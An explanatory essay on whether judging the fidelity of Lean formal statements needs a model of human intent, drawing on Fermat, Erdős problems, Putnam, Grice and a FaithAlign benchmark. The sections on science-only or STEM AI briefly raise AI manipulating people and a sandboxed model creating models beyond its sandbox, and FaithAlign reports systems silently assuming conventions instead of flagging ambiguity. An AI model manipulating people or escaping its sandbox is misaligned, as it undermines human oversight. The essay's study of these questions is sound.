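# Whether checking that a formal statement is faithful requires modelling human intent

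## Formal statements, fidelity and AI that does not model people

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Lean is a widely used proof assistant. Most work in Lean builds on its main library, Mathlib, which holds definitions and theorems that human experts review. People and AI systems now both write Lean proofs. Some of the AI-written proofs are millions of lines long, and nobody needs to read them to know that they hold.

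Lean checks whether a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not whether that statement matches the question people had asked. That second check now matters for AI safety as well as for mathematics, because some researchers want to build AI that is very capable in science and mathematics but knows almost nothing about human beings. Such a system could presumably write the proofs. It is much less clear that it could tell whether a formal statement expresses what people meant, since that seems to require knowing something about people.

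### A statement and its proof

In Lean, a statement and its proof are separate. A statement is a sentence in Lean's language, and it compiles if its grammar is right and every symbol is defined, whether or not it is true. A proof is code that must establish exactly that statement. People rarely write proofs at the lowest level. Instead they call tactics, small programs that carry out routine reasoning and produce a detailed proof term, which a program called the kernel then accepts or rejects. The Lean Language Reference, Lean's official manual, describes the kernel as minimal because it only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted. The kernel can also have bugs, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) records a fix for one that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement.

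Bugs aside, the kernel checks only the proof. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from "what does the theorem statement mean". Its strictest procedure uses a tool called comparator. Somebody writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through one or more checkers and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. Even then, the manual lists a human error in the trusted file among the things that can go wrong.

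Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a very small example of such an error in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on the Xena blog. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n greater than 2. Buzzard's Lean version has two lines. One imports Mathlib, and the other defines the statement:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

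The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The line therefore means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's theorem and it compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Because of this counterexample, no proof of the statement will compile.

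The repair is to exclude zero, and it takes slightly more care than the counterexample suggests. Ruling out only the case where all three numbers are zero would leave a = 0 and b = c = 1, which solves the equation for every n. Mathlib has its own statement of the theorem, which denies that there is any "nontrivial" solution in the natural numbers. The *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint*, the plan for a long-running project to formalize the proof, spells the condition out for n = 3: a, b and c are all non-zero. In the form of Buzzard's line, the repaired statement is:

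`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

(The condition on c is redundant, since two positive numbers cannot add up to zero, but it does no harm.)

The faulty line looks correct because the problem is in the library's definition of ℕ. A mathematician who starts counting at 1, as many do, would read the line and accept it. A formal statement therefore has to include every definition it depends on, down to the library's foundations. These definitions make up its definition chain, and a change to any of them can change what the top line means.

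Fermat's Last Theorem now has a complete Lean proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the company's AI, Claude, wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days in August 2026, and that the only Lean humans wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic also reports that Comparator then confirmed that the theorem proved matches Mathlib's own statement. This comparison between two pieces of Lean shows that the proof establishes Mathlib's version of the theorem, but not that Mathlib's version is Fermat's. Checking that requires reading the one-line statement and knowing what Fermat was claiming.

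### Fidelity, and three ways to lose it

The intended question is what the people who posed a problem wanted to know. The informal question is the problem as they wrote it in ordinary mathematical language, and the formal statement is the sentence in Lean with its definition chain. A formal statement is faithful, or has fidelity, when it has the same meaning as the intended question. One that compiles but is not faithful is a misformalization.

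The term comes from the people who collect such statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, led from Google DeepMind, of 7,559 problem statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research conjectures. The paper sorts misformalizations into three kinds by where the fault arises. In the first, the original text is accurate and explicit but the translation is wrong. In the second, the text is accurate but omits details that a formal statement needs. In the third, the text itself is not what its writer intended.

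That last case is why the standard has to be the intended question and not the wording. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems, reports an example from one of them, ProverBench. The problem takes the equation x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, sets u = y − 2x, and gives the whole-number solutions as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. Substituting y = u + 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the formula should be u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, with u and x swapped. A Lean version that follows the text exactly reproduces this mistake, and improving the translation will not remove it.

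A misformalization can fail in different ways, and how it fails decides what sort of check has a chance of finding it.

A formal statement can be false. Buzzard's version of Fermat is an example, and Lean's arithmetic conventions produce many more. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which include no negative numbers. The harmless-looking claim that (m − n) + n = m for all natural numbers is therefore false, because when m = 2 and n = 3, the left side is 3. But a false formal statement can still be faithful, since the conjecture it expresses may itself be false. *Formal Conjectures* already contained a Lean statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, when a counterexample appeared in 2026, and a formal disproof of that existing statement confirmed the counterexample.

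A formal statement can also be vacuous, which means true for a trivial reason. An if-then claim is true whenever its "if" part can never be satisfied. "Every natural number smaller than 0 is prime" is true because no natural number is smaller than 0, and the proof needs no fact about primes. In practice the impossible condition is harder to see. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an early version of a problem in the collection CombiBench that was meant to say that N is the smallest period of a pattern. The Lean code required that no natural number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and 0 is a period, since shifting a pattern by 0 leaves it unchanged. No pattern could meet the requirement, so anything followed from it.

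*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of formula 7.13.5 from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work. The formula concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that come up in optics. The Lean version assumed that a list of zeros was complete and in a certain order. When the code was translated back into ordinary language, it passed as faithful. Only a review of the proof revealed that the two assumptions contradicted each other.

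Definitions can cause the same failure. A new definition cannot make Lean inconsistent, but *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) notes of its own formalization that a definition can turn out to be one that nothing satisfies. A theorem about all objects of that kind is then true but worthless. The paper proposes constructing examples in Lean, in this case the Wolf spaces, to rule this out. The main theorem could also be vacuous because the formalization takes several published results as hypotheses. If one of them is false as formalized, nobody can ever prove it, so the theorem can never be applied.

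The remaining possibility is that a formal statement is true and consistent but does not match the original problem. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x² + y² ≥ 2xy and also asks when the two sides are equal. A Lean statement with only the inequality is a valid theorem, but it leaves out the second half of the problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a formal statement that dropped an equality case in this way.

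A larger example comes from the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. One claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the main result. He also reports that, of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, so it would be unfair to call these translation errors. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title, however, could naturally but wrongly conclude that the main theorem had been checked.

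This failure is the hardest of these to detect from inside Lean. A strong enough prover could in principle disprove a false statement, or derive a contradiction from contradictory hypotheses, without knowing the original question. Corollary 5.4 has neither defect, so recognizing it as the wrong theorem requires comparing it with the right one.

### Human models and the science-only AI

The idea of an AI without knowledge of people comes from a different literature. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) distinguish what people want upon reflection from the stand-ins used to evaluate what they want, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. They call a model of these stand-ins a human model, and give the example of a machine-learning system that predicts whether people would say yes or no to any described outcome. They also include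 models that imitate other aspects of human thinking or behaviour without explicitly aiming to capture preferences.

This definition is broad and very probably covers today's general-purpose language models. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI that learns from human text and video to be much more likely to develop human models than one that learns in a computer-generated virtual world.

A science-only AI would be an AI trained to be capable in science and mathematics while holding as little information about people as possible. Some information is unavoidable, because even abstract puzzles carry some about whoever designed them, as Kumar and Garrabrant concede. Hubinger (2020) describes the best-known version, STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would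 also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, to make sure that it is not thinking about anything outside that sandbox. Hubinger thinks restricting the training problems is not sufficient, since a model that considers only its sandbox might still create other models that consider things outside it. A STEM AI also could not help with research on aligning AI with human beings, because its safety is supposed to come from not thinking about them.

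People want such a system because an AI that knows little about human psychology should be much less able to trick or manipulate anyone. It might still deliver much of what they hope for from advanced AI, such as cures for major illnesses.

Theorem proving looks like the ideal job for it. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves mention theorem proving as a task that one can specify without reference to people, and the kernel can mark the answers without asking anybody's opinion. (Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not settle whether a science-only AI could do as well, since Anthropic used a general-purpose model.)

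But suppose somebody gives a science-only AI Buzzard's two-line statement and asks it for a proof or a disproof. It returns the counterexample a = b = c = 0, n = 3, which the kernel correctly accepts. Somebody who knows the history sees at once that this is irrelevant to what Fermat claimed, but the AI has correctly answered the only question it was given and has no obvious reason to look further.

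The kernel checks only the proof. Someone or something must first turn the question into a formal statement, and must later judge whether the result answers the question. The first task is one instance of what Kumar and Garrabrant call the specification problem. People currently do much of this work. In *Formal Conjectures*, any result on an open conjecture is manually inspected for fidelity, since the proof may have settled a misformalized statement instead of the intended one. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this danger "specification risk" and make the human responsible for it.

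Whether people must remain the judges of fidelity is disputed. One position is that they must, and that no AI without a model of people can take over the task. Another is that an AI could compare a text with a formal statement without modelling the people who wrote the text, because reading mathematical language is enough. The most ambitious position is that mathematics alone can settle whether a statement is faithful, without consulting the people asking or their words.

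## The case that people must judge fidelity

The argument for leaving fidelity to people runs in four steps.

1. A formal statement is faithful only if it means what the people who asked the question meant.
2. What they meant is a fact about those people.
3. A system with no model of those people has no access to that fact.
4. Such a system therefore cannot judge fidelity.

Step 1 is hard to dispute because it nearly restates the definition of fidelity. Someone who denies step 3 thinks that reading mathematical language is enough, because the text and the conventions of the field determine the meaning. Someone who denies step 2 thinks that mathematics alone can settle the matter. On this view, which statement is the natural one in a given area is a fact about mathematics, and the people who asked the question were only trying to express that statement, with more or less skill.

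Even if every step holds, the argument rules out a science-only AI as a judge of fidelity, but not a general-purpose language model. The conclusion that people must judge also depends on a decision, made for safety, to bar any AI with a model of humans from the job.

Judging fidelity here means more than catching some misformalizations. A system could catch some by rejecting every statement it can prove in two lines, without knowing anything about people. But according to the argument, it could not tell whether such a statement was a misformalization or a faithful statement of an easy theorem.

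### The specification problem

Kumar and Garrabrant come close to this argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* when they discuss the difficulties of their own proposal. They define the specification problem as how to specify the behaviour people want, and only that behaviour, in a complex domain. In their view, without human models, either humans alone or systems that do not model humans must turn each useful task into a precise one that no longer refers to people. They found it hard to see how such systems could do this when the task starts out vague.

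Their reason is that explicit specifications are fragile, because people usually leave out something they care about. Researchers have responded by giving machines vaguer, higher-level instructions and letting them work out the details. A model of people is useful for working out those details.

In 2019, two researchers reported that they did not see a way, which does not prove that none exists. Their running example is a transit system for a new city, and their claim was not about mathematics. They take theorem proving to be well specified and ask only how anyone would get from a solution to a better future. Recent work on the Erdős problems suggests that mathematics has the specification problem too, although one could conclude otherwise from their view of theorem proving.

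### Seven hundred open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left behind a large number of unsolved problems. In 2023 another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, started a website that collects them, and by early 2026 it listed 1,179. Many are short and need little background, so AI developers have used them as a test.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that the website listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia is a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. It works in ordinary mathematical language, not Lean, and includes a verifier that checks its own answers. The verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly filtered these, and specialists then examined the 27 that remained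 of interest.

The graders could not classify 12 of the 212 answers, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 relied on interpretations that missed the problem's point and often made it trivial.

So about four in five of the correct answers answered the wrong question. Misreadings are heavily over-represented among the correct answers, because a hard problem usually stays unsolved when Aletheia reads it properly, while a misreading that makes it easy produces a correct proof. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many problems have faulty wording. The 50 cases are about 7 percent of the 700 problems tried, though there may be others among the problems that Aletheia failed to solve.

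The causes of the errors matter more to the argument than their number. Feng and colleagues traced some to omissions or copying mistakes, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers, but most came from technical terms with more than one accepted definition, such as "completeness", which has a strong and a weak sense. Bloom's website states which conventions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia that information. A reader with the right page could presumably have avoided many of these errors without thinking about Erdős, which supports those who deny step 3.

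Aletheia was also built on Gemini, a general-purpose model rather than a science-only AI. It therefore had whatever knowledge of people can be learned from their writing, and it still answered the wrong question 50 times. The study shows that experts caught errors that a capable system and its verifier had missed, but it cannot show that the cause was a missing model of people.

Feng and colleagues report that the longest and hardest part of the project was finding out whether the answers were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. This investigation substantially reduced the count of meaningful solutions, and the count dropped again when outside experts saw the results. People make mistakes in this work too. Feng and colleagues add that formal verification cannot help with any of it.

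Their Appendix A describes a case that nearly went unnoticed. Problem 75 is about infinite graphs, which are networks of points with some pairs joined. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its points so that no two joined points share a colour. An independent set is a set of points with no joined pairs. The problem is to find a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the first uncountable infinity, such that for every ε > 0, once n is large enough, every piece with n points contains an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) points.

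Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a graph of chromatic number ℵ₁ in which any piece that needs k colours (k ≥ 3) has at least 2^(2^(k−3)) points. A piece with n points therefore needs at most log₂(log₂ n) + 3 colours. Some colour must then cover at least n / (log₂(log₂ n) + 3) points, and these points form an independent set. Because log₂(log₂ n) grows so slowly, this set has more than n^(1−ε) points once n is large enough.

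The proof is correct and the problem is not trivial. But external experts pointed out that the website did not state the intended question. Bloom's site had accurately copied a mistake from a 1995 paper by Erdős. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and again in another 1995 paper.

The missing condition is about the size of the whole graph. The appendix also discusses a stronger variant, whose correct form requires the graph to have ℵ₁ points as well as chromatic number ℵ₁. A second Google DeepMind model had solved the variant as printed, after a human repaired one step. The points of the graph in its solution are pairs drawn from an ordered set of size 2^ℵ₁, which is larger than ℵ₁, so the graph satisfies the printed question but is too big for the intended one. A filter for suspiciously easy proofs might well have missed this case.

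### Problem 124: a missing condition

In problem 124, the bases are whole numbers, all at least 3, chosen so that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen bases, with no power of any base used twice.

The difficulty of the problem depends on whether 1 counts as a power. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of the *Formal Conjectures* collection, now gives two Lean statements. The easier one allows all powers of each base d from d⁰ = 1 upwards. The harder one fixes a nonzero number k, allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, and requires that no number greater than 1 divide all the bases. This condition is necessary without the 1s because if all the bases were even, every sum would be even.

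If the 1s are included, a short argument settles the question. For any power x on the list and each base d, the powers of d smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series. Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So when all the powers are listed in order of size, each exceeds the sum of the smaller ones by at most 1. Brown's criterion, a theorem about such lists, then implies that every positive whole number is a sum of distinct entries.

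This argument fails without the 1s. For the bases 3, 4 and 7 with k = 1, the geometric series guarantees a total of only x − 4, but Brown's criterion requires x − 1. The smallest entry is also 3, so no sum equals 1 or 2, though that alone would not matter because the question concerns only large numbers. The harder statement may still be true, but it needs a different proof.

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, proved the easier version within hours. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematicians Boris Alexeev and Terence Tao on the result. Alexeev, who ran the system, believed the Lean statement was faithful to the conjecture on the website, or rather to a slightly stronger one. Tao wrote that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's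 criterion. Both can be right, because Alexeev compared the Lean code with the website and Tao compared the website with what Erdős had wanted to ask.

Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread from the Lean community's chat forum, records the first morning's discussion. Buzzard asked that someone who knew the Erdős problems confirm that the statement was the right one before everyone got excited. Bloom replied a few hours later that Erdős really had asked the easier question, in two little-known problem collections that he wrote alone, both dated 1997. The harder question is in the original 1996 paper, which Erdős wrote with three others, and the AI's proof did not appear to address it.

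The background to that paper supports Bloom's account. A list of numbers is "complete" if every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct entries. In a published summary of Burr, Erdös and colleagues (1996), *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers*, Burr recalls an earlier theorem about products of powers of two numbers a and b with no common factor. The list of these products is complete however large the starting exponents are. The paper takes up "the analogous question" for pure powers. An analogue of that theorem would naturally let the powers start at any exponent, as the harder version does.

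Erdős's intent in the later collections is less clear. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind, known that the other was easy, and written the problem down wrongly. But Bloom called this pure speculation and said that the 1996 paper's failure to mention the easy argument was weak evidence that all four authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant exactly what he wrote in 1997, in which case Aristotle answered the question he intended. Tao, in his remark, treated it as a fact that Erdős had left something out by mistake. The two experts had much the same texts available but differed in how confident they were that Erdős had made a mistake.

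### Problem 728: trivial answers

If a + b is at most n, then a!·b! divides n!. Erdős had shown that it can still divide n! when a + b exceeds n, but only if the excess is at most about a constant times log n. In Problem 728, which goes back to Erdős, Graham and colleagues (1975), *On the Prime Factors of (2n choose n)*, a!·b! only has to divide n!·(a + b − n)!. The question is how large the excess a + b − n can be.

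The website's version required a and b to be larger than εn, for some small ε, and the excess to be larger than a multiple of log n, but it set no upper limit. If b = n, the excess is a, and the condition is that a!·n! divides n!·a!, which is always true because the two products are equal. Taking a = n/2, for instance, makes the excess far larger than log n. This solution uses no number theory, so no mathematician would have needed to pose the problem in this form.

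The repaired Lean statement in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* requires the excess to lie between C log n and C′ log n. This excludes the trick when n is large, because an excess of more than εn is then far above C′ log n, but it does not exclude it for every small n. With b = n = 20, a = 4, C = 1 and C′ = 2, the excess is 4, which lies between log 20 ≈ 3 and 2 log 20 ≈ 6, so all the conditions hold for any ε below 0.2. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, Sothanaphan (2026) writes up a theorem that excludes the trick entirely. It also requires a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n, and it provides infinitely many solutions.

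The order of events shows what people contributed. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. According to Sothanaphan, the website's wording was vague at the time, and nobody was sure whether Barreto's version was the one Erdős had intended. Participants in the website's forum discussed this and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum had identified as the real problem. It could, and Aristotle finished the new Lean proof on 6 January.

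Lean had accepted both proofs, and the first counted as partial only because of how the forum read the problem. Barreto later clarified that no human had supplied a mathematical idea, and people now describe the solution as autonomous. That seems fair as a description of the proof, but the question came from the forum. In a post that January, Terence Tao wrote that Erdős had misformulated the problem and that the website's community had reconstructed its intended spirit only in the previous few months.

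The trivial answers clearly showed that something was wrong, but not how to fix it. One could limit the excess to the scale of log n, or keep a and b below (1 − ε)n and leave the excess free. Tao observed that the method in the proof can give an excess of exp(c√(log n)) for some small constant c, which eventually outgrows every multiple of log n, so the second version allows answers that the first rules out. Erdős's earlier theorem is a reason to care about log n, since it limits the excess to that scale under the stricter requirement. Nobody had to choose between the versions, because the theorem that Sothanaphan writes up meets both sets of conditions.

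### Whether the experts were modelling Erdős

Nobody could ask Erdős, who died in September 1996. The experts relied on his papers, related theorems and how easy the literal question turned out to be, all of which are on record. A critic can therefore argue that the experts had no special access to Erdős's mind, and that a machine could use the same record without modelling human intent. If the critic is right, step 3 is false.

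The reply is that inferring intention from the record already involves modelling a person. An easy answer casts doubt on the wording only if one assumes that Erdős would not knowingly have asked something so easy. Bloom's remarks on problem 124 concern what Erdős may have known, what he may have had in mind, and what he and his co-authors probably failed to notice. Under the broad definition in *Thoughts on Human Models*, that is a human model, even though Erdős is dead and the evidence is all on paper.

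This reply works best for problem 124. Both versions make sense, both appeared under Erdős's name, and it is hard to see how anyone could say which one he meant in 1997, if he had settled on one, without some view of what he was thinking. The reply is weaker for problem 728, because a rule to discard any reading with trivial solutions would have caught the fault, and such a rule contains very little information about people. That rule would not have helped with problem 75, but a system that compared Erdős's three papers could have detected that one of them lacked a condition. It would still need an assumption about the author to call the omission a slip rather than a new question. That assumption could be minimal, such as that mathematicians who restate an old problem usually mean the old problem, and it would be almost useless for manipulating anyone.

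## The case that reading mathematical language is enough

A reader who assumes that mathematicians restating an old problem usually mean the old problem is relying on knowledge of how mathematicians write, not on knowledge of Erdős in particular. Anyone can gain that knowledge by reading enough mathematics. People who think reading is enough generalize from this, and hold that a question's meaning lies in the field's shared conventions and in the definitions that the text gives or cites. On this view, a checker would have to know the language of mathematics very well, but would not need to know what the asker had in mind.

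A lot of ordinary fidelity checking fits this description. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026; not the group that tested Aletheia) discusses an exercise on page 546 of Serge Lang's textbook *Algebra*. The exercise is to prove that Nⁿ = 0 whenever N is an n × n matrix with zeros on and below its diagonal. A Lean version takes the entries of N to be real numbers, which nothing in the exercise rules out. But Lang's convention, given on page 503, is that matrix entries come from a commutative ring, a far more general kind of number system, so the Lean version covers only a special case. To notice this, a checker has to find the convention on page 503, but it doesn't have to model Lang's psychology.

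### Putnam and Grice on meaning

Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) supports the public view. Putnam imagines a planet just like Earth except that the liquid called "water" there is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knows any chemistry, a speaker on Earth and his exact double on the other planet could have all the same thoughts about "water", yet one is talking about H₂O and the other about XYZ. So what a word applies to does not depend only on the speaker's state of mind.

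Putnam also says he cannot tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he relies on other people who can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Mathematics seems to work the same way. If a student with only a hazy idea of compactness asks whether every compact set is closed, the question is about compactness as topologists define it. Topologists have also written their definition down, so a machine can look it up.

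However, Putnam's account concerns what words apply to, which may not be what the speaker wanted. If Putnam asks a gardener to fell the elm while thinking of the beech, he has asked for the wrong tree, and fidelity depends on the tree he had in mind. His main examples are also substances and species, where scientists can discover what the samples have in common. They can't discover whether "positive" includes zero, because the word is used both ways.

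A reply to Putnam, *Individualism, Externalism and Idiolectical Meaning*, disputes that this division of labour is linguistic. Speakers can intend a word to cover whatever shares the underlying structure of typical samples. That intention already fixes what the word applies to, and experts only help identify those things. This account again relies on an intention, but one so general that it reveals almost nothing about the individual speaker.

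Paul Grice's theory starts from intentions, so it mostly counts against the public view. In *Meaning* (1957), Grice argues that to mean something by an utterance is, roughly, to intend it to have an effect on an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Suppose someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mrs X being too familiar with another man. The photograph would have its effect even if Mr X had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene works only if he realizes that somebody is trying to tell him something, so only the drawing has a meaning in Grice's sense. Grice also sympathizes with the idea that a sign's general meaning depends on what its users mean by it on particular occasions, though he grants that this is controversial.

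Yet Grice's account of how people discover intentions fits the public view much better. Unless we have good reason to think otherwise, we take speakers to intend what their words normally convey. When the words are ambiguous, we look at the context. For example, somebody who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. So even if meaning consists of intentions, the evidence for it can be public, and a checker only needs the evidence. Grice therefore gives a reason to accept step 2 of the four-step argument for human judges, that what people meant is a fact about them, but also a reason to doubt step 3, that a system without a model of those people has no access to that fact.

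Writers also leave things unsaid on purpose. In *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and hears that he likes his colleagues and has not been to prison yet. The speaker suggests something without saying it, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person who might steal. Grice calls this an implicature. Hearers can work it out because they assume that speakers cooperate by being as informative as the conversation requires, saying what they believe, staying relevant and expressing themselves clearly. They combine this assumption with the conventional meaning of the words, the context, their background knowledge and the fact that all of this is available to both sides.

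Mathematicians rely on the same kind of cooperation when they write that Fermat's equation has no solutions and expect readers to ignore those in which a variable is zero. Grice's reconstruction of the hearer's reasoning makes many claims about what the speaker thinks and knows, so it involves modelling a mind. But that mind could be any cooperative writer's, so the reader doesn't need to model Fermat in particular.

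This does not extend to conditions omitted by mistake. For Grice, an implicature requires a speaker who thinks the audience can work out the unstated part. An author who forgot to write down a condition, as Erdős may have done in problem 124, has no such thought, so recovering the condition takes more than the ordinary inference readers use to fill in what a writer chose to leave out.

### Three grades of modelling

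"Modelling people" can require very different amounts of knowledge about them. A checker might model only the conventions of a language, meaning how mathematicians in some field use words and what they usually leave unsaid. It might model the author, including what that person knew, wanted to find out and could have overlooked. Or it might model the reviewer, and predict whether the person who reads its verdict will agree. A model of the reviewer is a clear case of what Kumar and Garrabrant call a human model, since it predicts approval. Conventions and facts about the author are instead evidence about whether the formal statement is faithful.

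In English, "positive" usually means greater than zero. The French *positif* usually includes zero, and some authors who write in English follow the French usage. A Lean statement has to use either 0 < x or 0 ≤ x. "The square of every real number is positive" is true only if zero counts as positive. "Every positive number has a whole-number multiple greater than 1" is true only if zero is excluded, because every multiple of 0 is 0.

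A checker that relies only on conventions can look for a definition in the text or its references. It can also look for "strictly positive" elsewhere in the text, which would suggest that plain "positive" includes zero. Choosing whichever reading makes the sentence true works for a textbook theorem, but not for an open conjecture. If the text gives no clue, the checker should report that the wording is ambiguous. A model of the author might also use the fact that she trained in Paris. A model of the reviewer could make things worse, because a reviewer who has never met the French usage will approve 0 < x even if the author meant 0 ≤ x, and a checker built to predict approval will then pass the misformalization.

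Suppose someone conjectures that every positive integer n has a multiple whose decimal digits are all 0 or 1. Read literally, this is trivial, because 0 is a multiple of every integer. Anyone used to such problems adds "other than 0" without thinking about who wrote the conjecture. The corrected claim has a nontrivial proof. Among the first n + 1 numbers in the list 1, 11, 111, …, two must leave the same remainder when divided by n, so n divides their difference, which is a row of 1s followed by 0s.

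Here conventions both show the fault and determine how to fix it. In problem 728 they showed the fault but allowed more than one fix, and in problem 124 choosing between the two versions required a view about what Erdős intended. So conventions seem to detect more faults than they can fix. A checker that used only conventions would still be useful in the harder cases if it did not pass the statement and left the choice to someone else.

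A defender of the public view might set aside what Erdős intended and argue that a published question belongs to the field, so the right repair is whatever number theorists now want answered. This standard is coherent and fits Putnam's picture, but it gives up fidelity to the intended question and still depends on what people want.

### How well AI systems read

In October 2026 Feng, Mao and colleagues released FaithAlign, a test of this kind of reading. It contains 460 pairs of an informal text and a Lean statement. Four graduate-level experts spent about eight person-months matching the two sides phrase by phrase and marking each of the resulting 4,982 links as faithful or unfaithful. They also attached the passages and Lean definitions needed to understand each pair. Where the source left a choice open, they wrote down an assumption that settles it. A Lean statement counts as unfaithful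 if it has at least one unfaithful link, and 296 of the 460 do.

The eight AI systems in the test had to produce the links and labels themselves. GPT-6 Astra was the best at finding defects, and the results for it look very different depending on the measure:

| What GPT-6 Astra had to do | Score |
|---|---|
| Tell faithful statements from unfaithful ones (accuracy averaged over the two groups) | 93.1% |
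| Locate and label the individual defects (defect F1) | 47.8% |
| Find every defect in a statement that has at least one | 34.3% |
| Find every defect in a statement that has two or more | 4.5% |

The F1 score combines the share of real defects that the system found with the share of its reported defects that were real, and gives partial credit when the selected passages only overlap. The scores are low partly because this scoring is strict. If one broad link can count as several narrow ones, the last two figures rise to 39.2 and 9.8 percent, which are still low.

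The 93.1 percent figure is more relevant to deciding whether to accept a statement, since one real defect is enough to reject it. It probably overstates the system's accuracy a little, because the system can correctly judge a statement unfaithful while objecting to the wrong phrase. The lower scores matter for repairing a statement, since fixing the one defect that the checker found may leave others. They also show that Astra often failed to use the context it was given. It produced no matching link for 68.6 percent of the defects that involved that context.

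A companion set, FaithAlign-Gap, contains 146 items from which Feng, Mao and colleagues withheld the informal context and the assumptions. For 85 of them, reasonable readings lead to opposite verdicts, so the correct answer is "undecidable". Astra gave that answer for only 28.2 percent of the 85. The experts also prepared two full versions of each of the 85, one with a context that makes the Lean statement faithful and one with a context that makes it unfaithful. Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9 percent of cases. For 52 of the 85 items, it judged both versions correctly on all three runs but still gave a definite verdict on all three runs without the context.

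One item is Euclid's theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Euclid's definition of "isosceles" excludes equilateral triangles, while many modern authors include them. The Lean version requires only that two sides be equal, so it fits the modern convention and is broader than Euclid's. Astra was right every time when it was told which convention to use, but answered "faithful" every time when it wasn't. The mismatch is harmless to anyone who wants to use the theorem, since the broader version implies the narrower one. On Lang's matrix exercise, by contrast, Astra recognized on every run that the missing context mattered.

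These results support the public view when the conventions are written down, because reading them then nearly always gave the right verdict. They also give reason for caution when a convention is missing, because the systems usually supplied their own without saying so. I don't think a poor model of the author explains this. A system could notice that "isosceles" has two definitions by knowing the language better, without knowing any more about Euclid. But all eight systems are general-purpose models, so FaithAlign cannot show how well a science-only AI would read mathematical language.

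### Judging without a reference answer

A checker is easier to build when an expert has already written a correct formal statement to compare against, but a new question usually doesn't have one. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) examines what imperfect checks can achieve without such a statement. Its system drafts a formalization, runs eight checks on it and revises it up to five times. Four of the checks use the proof assistant. A language model carries out most of the other four, which test whether the symbols stand for the right concepts, whether each formal statement matches its source sentence, whether any claim is missing and whether the conclusion follows.

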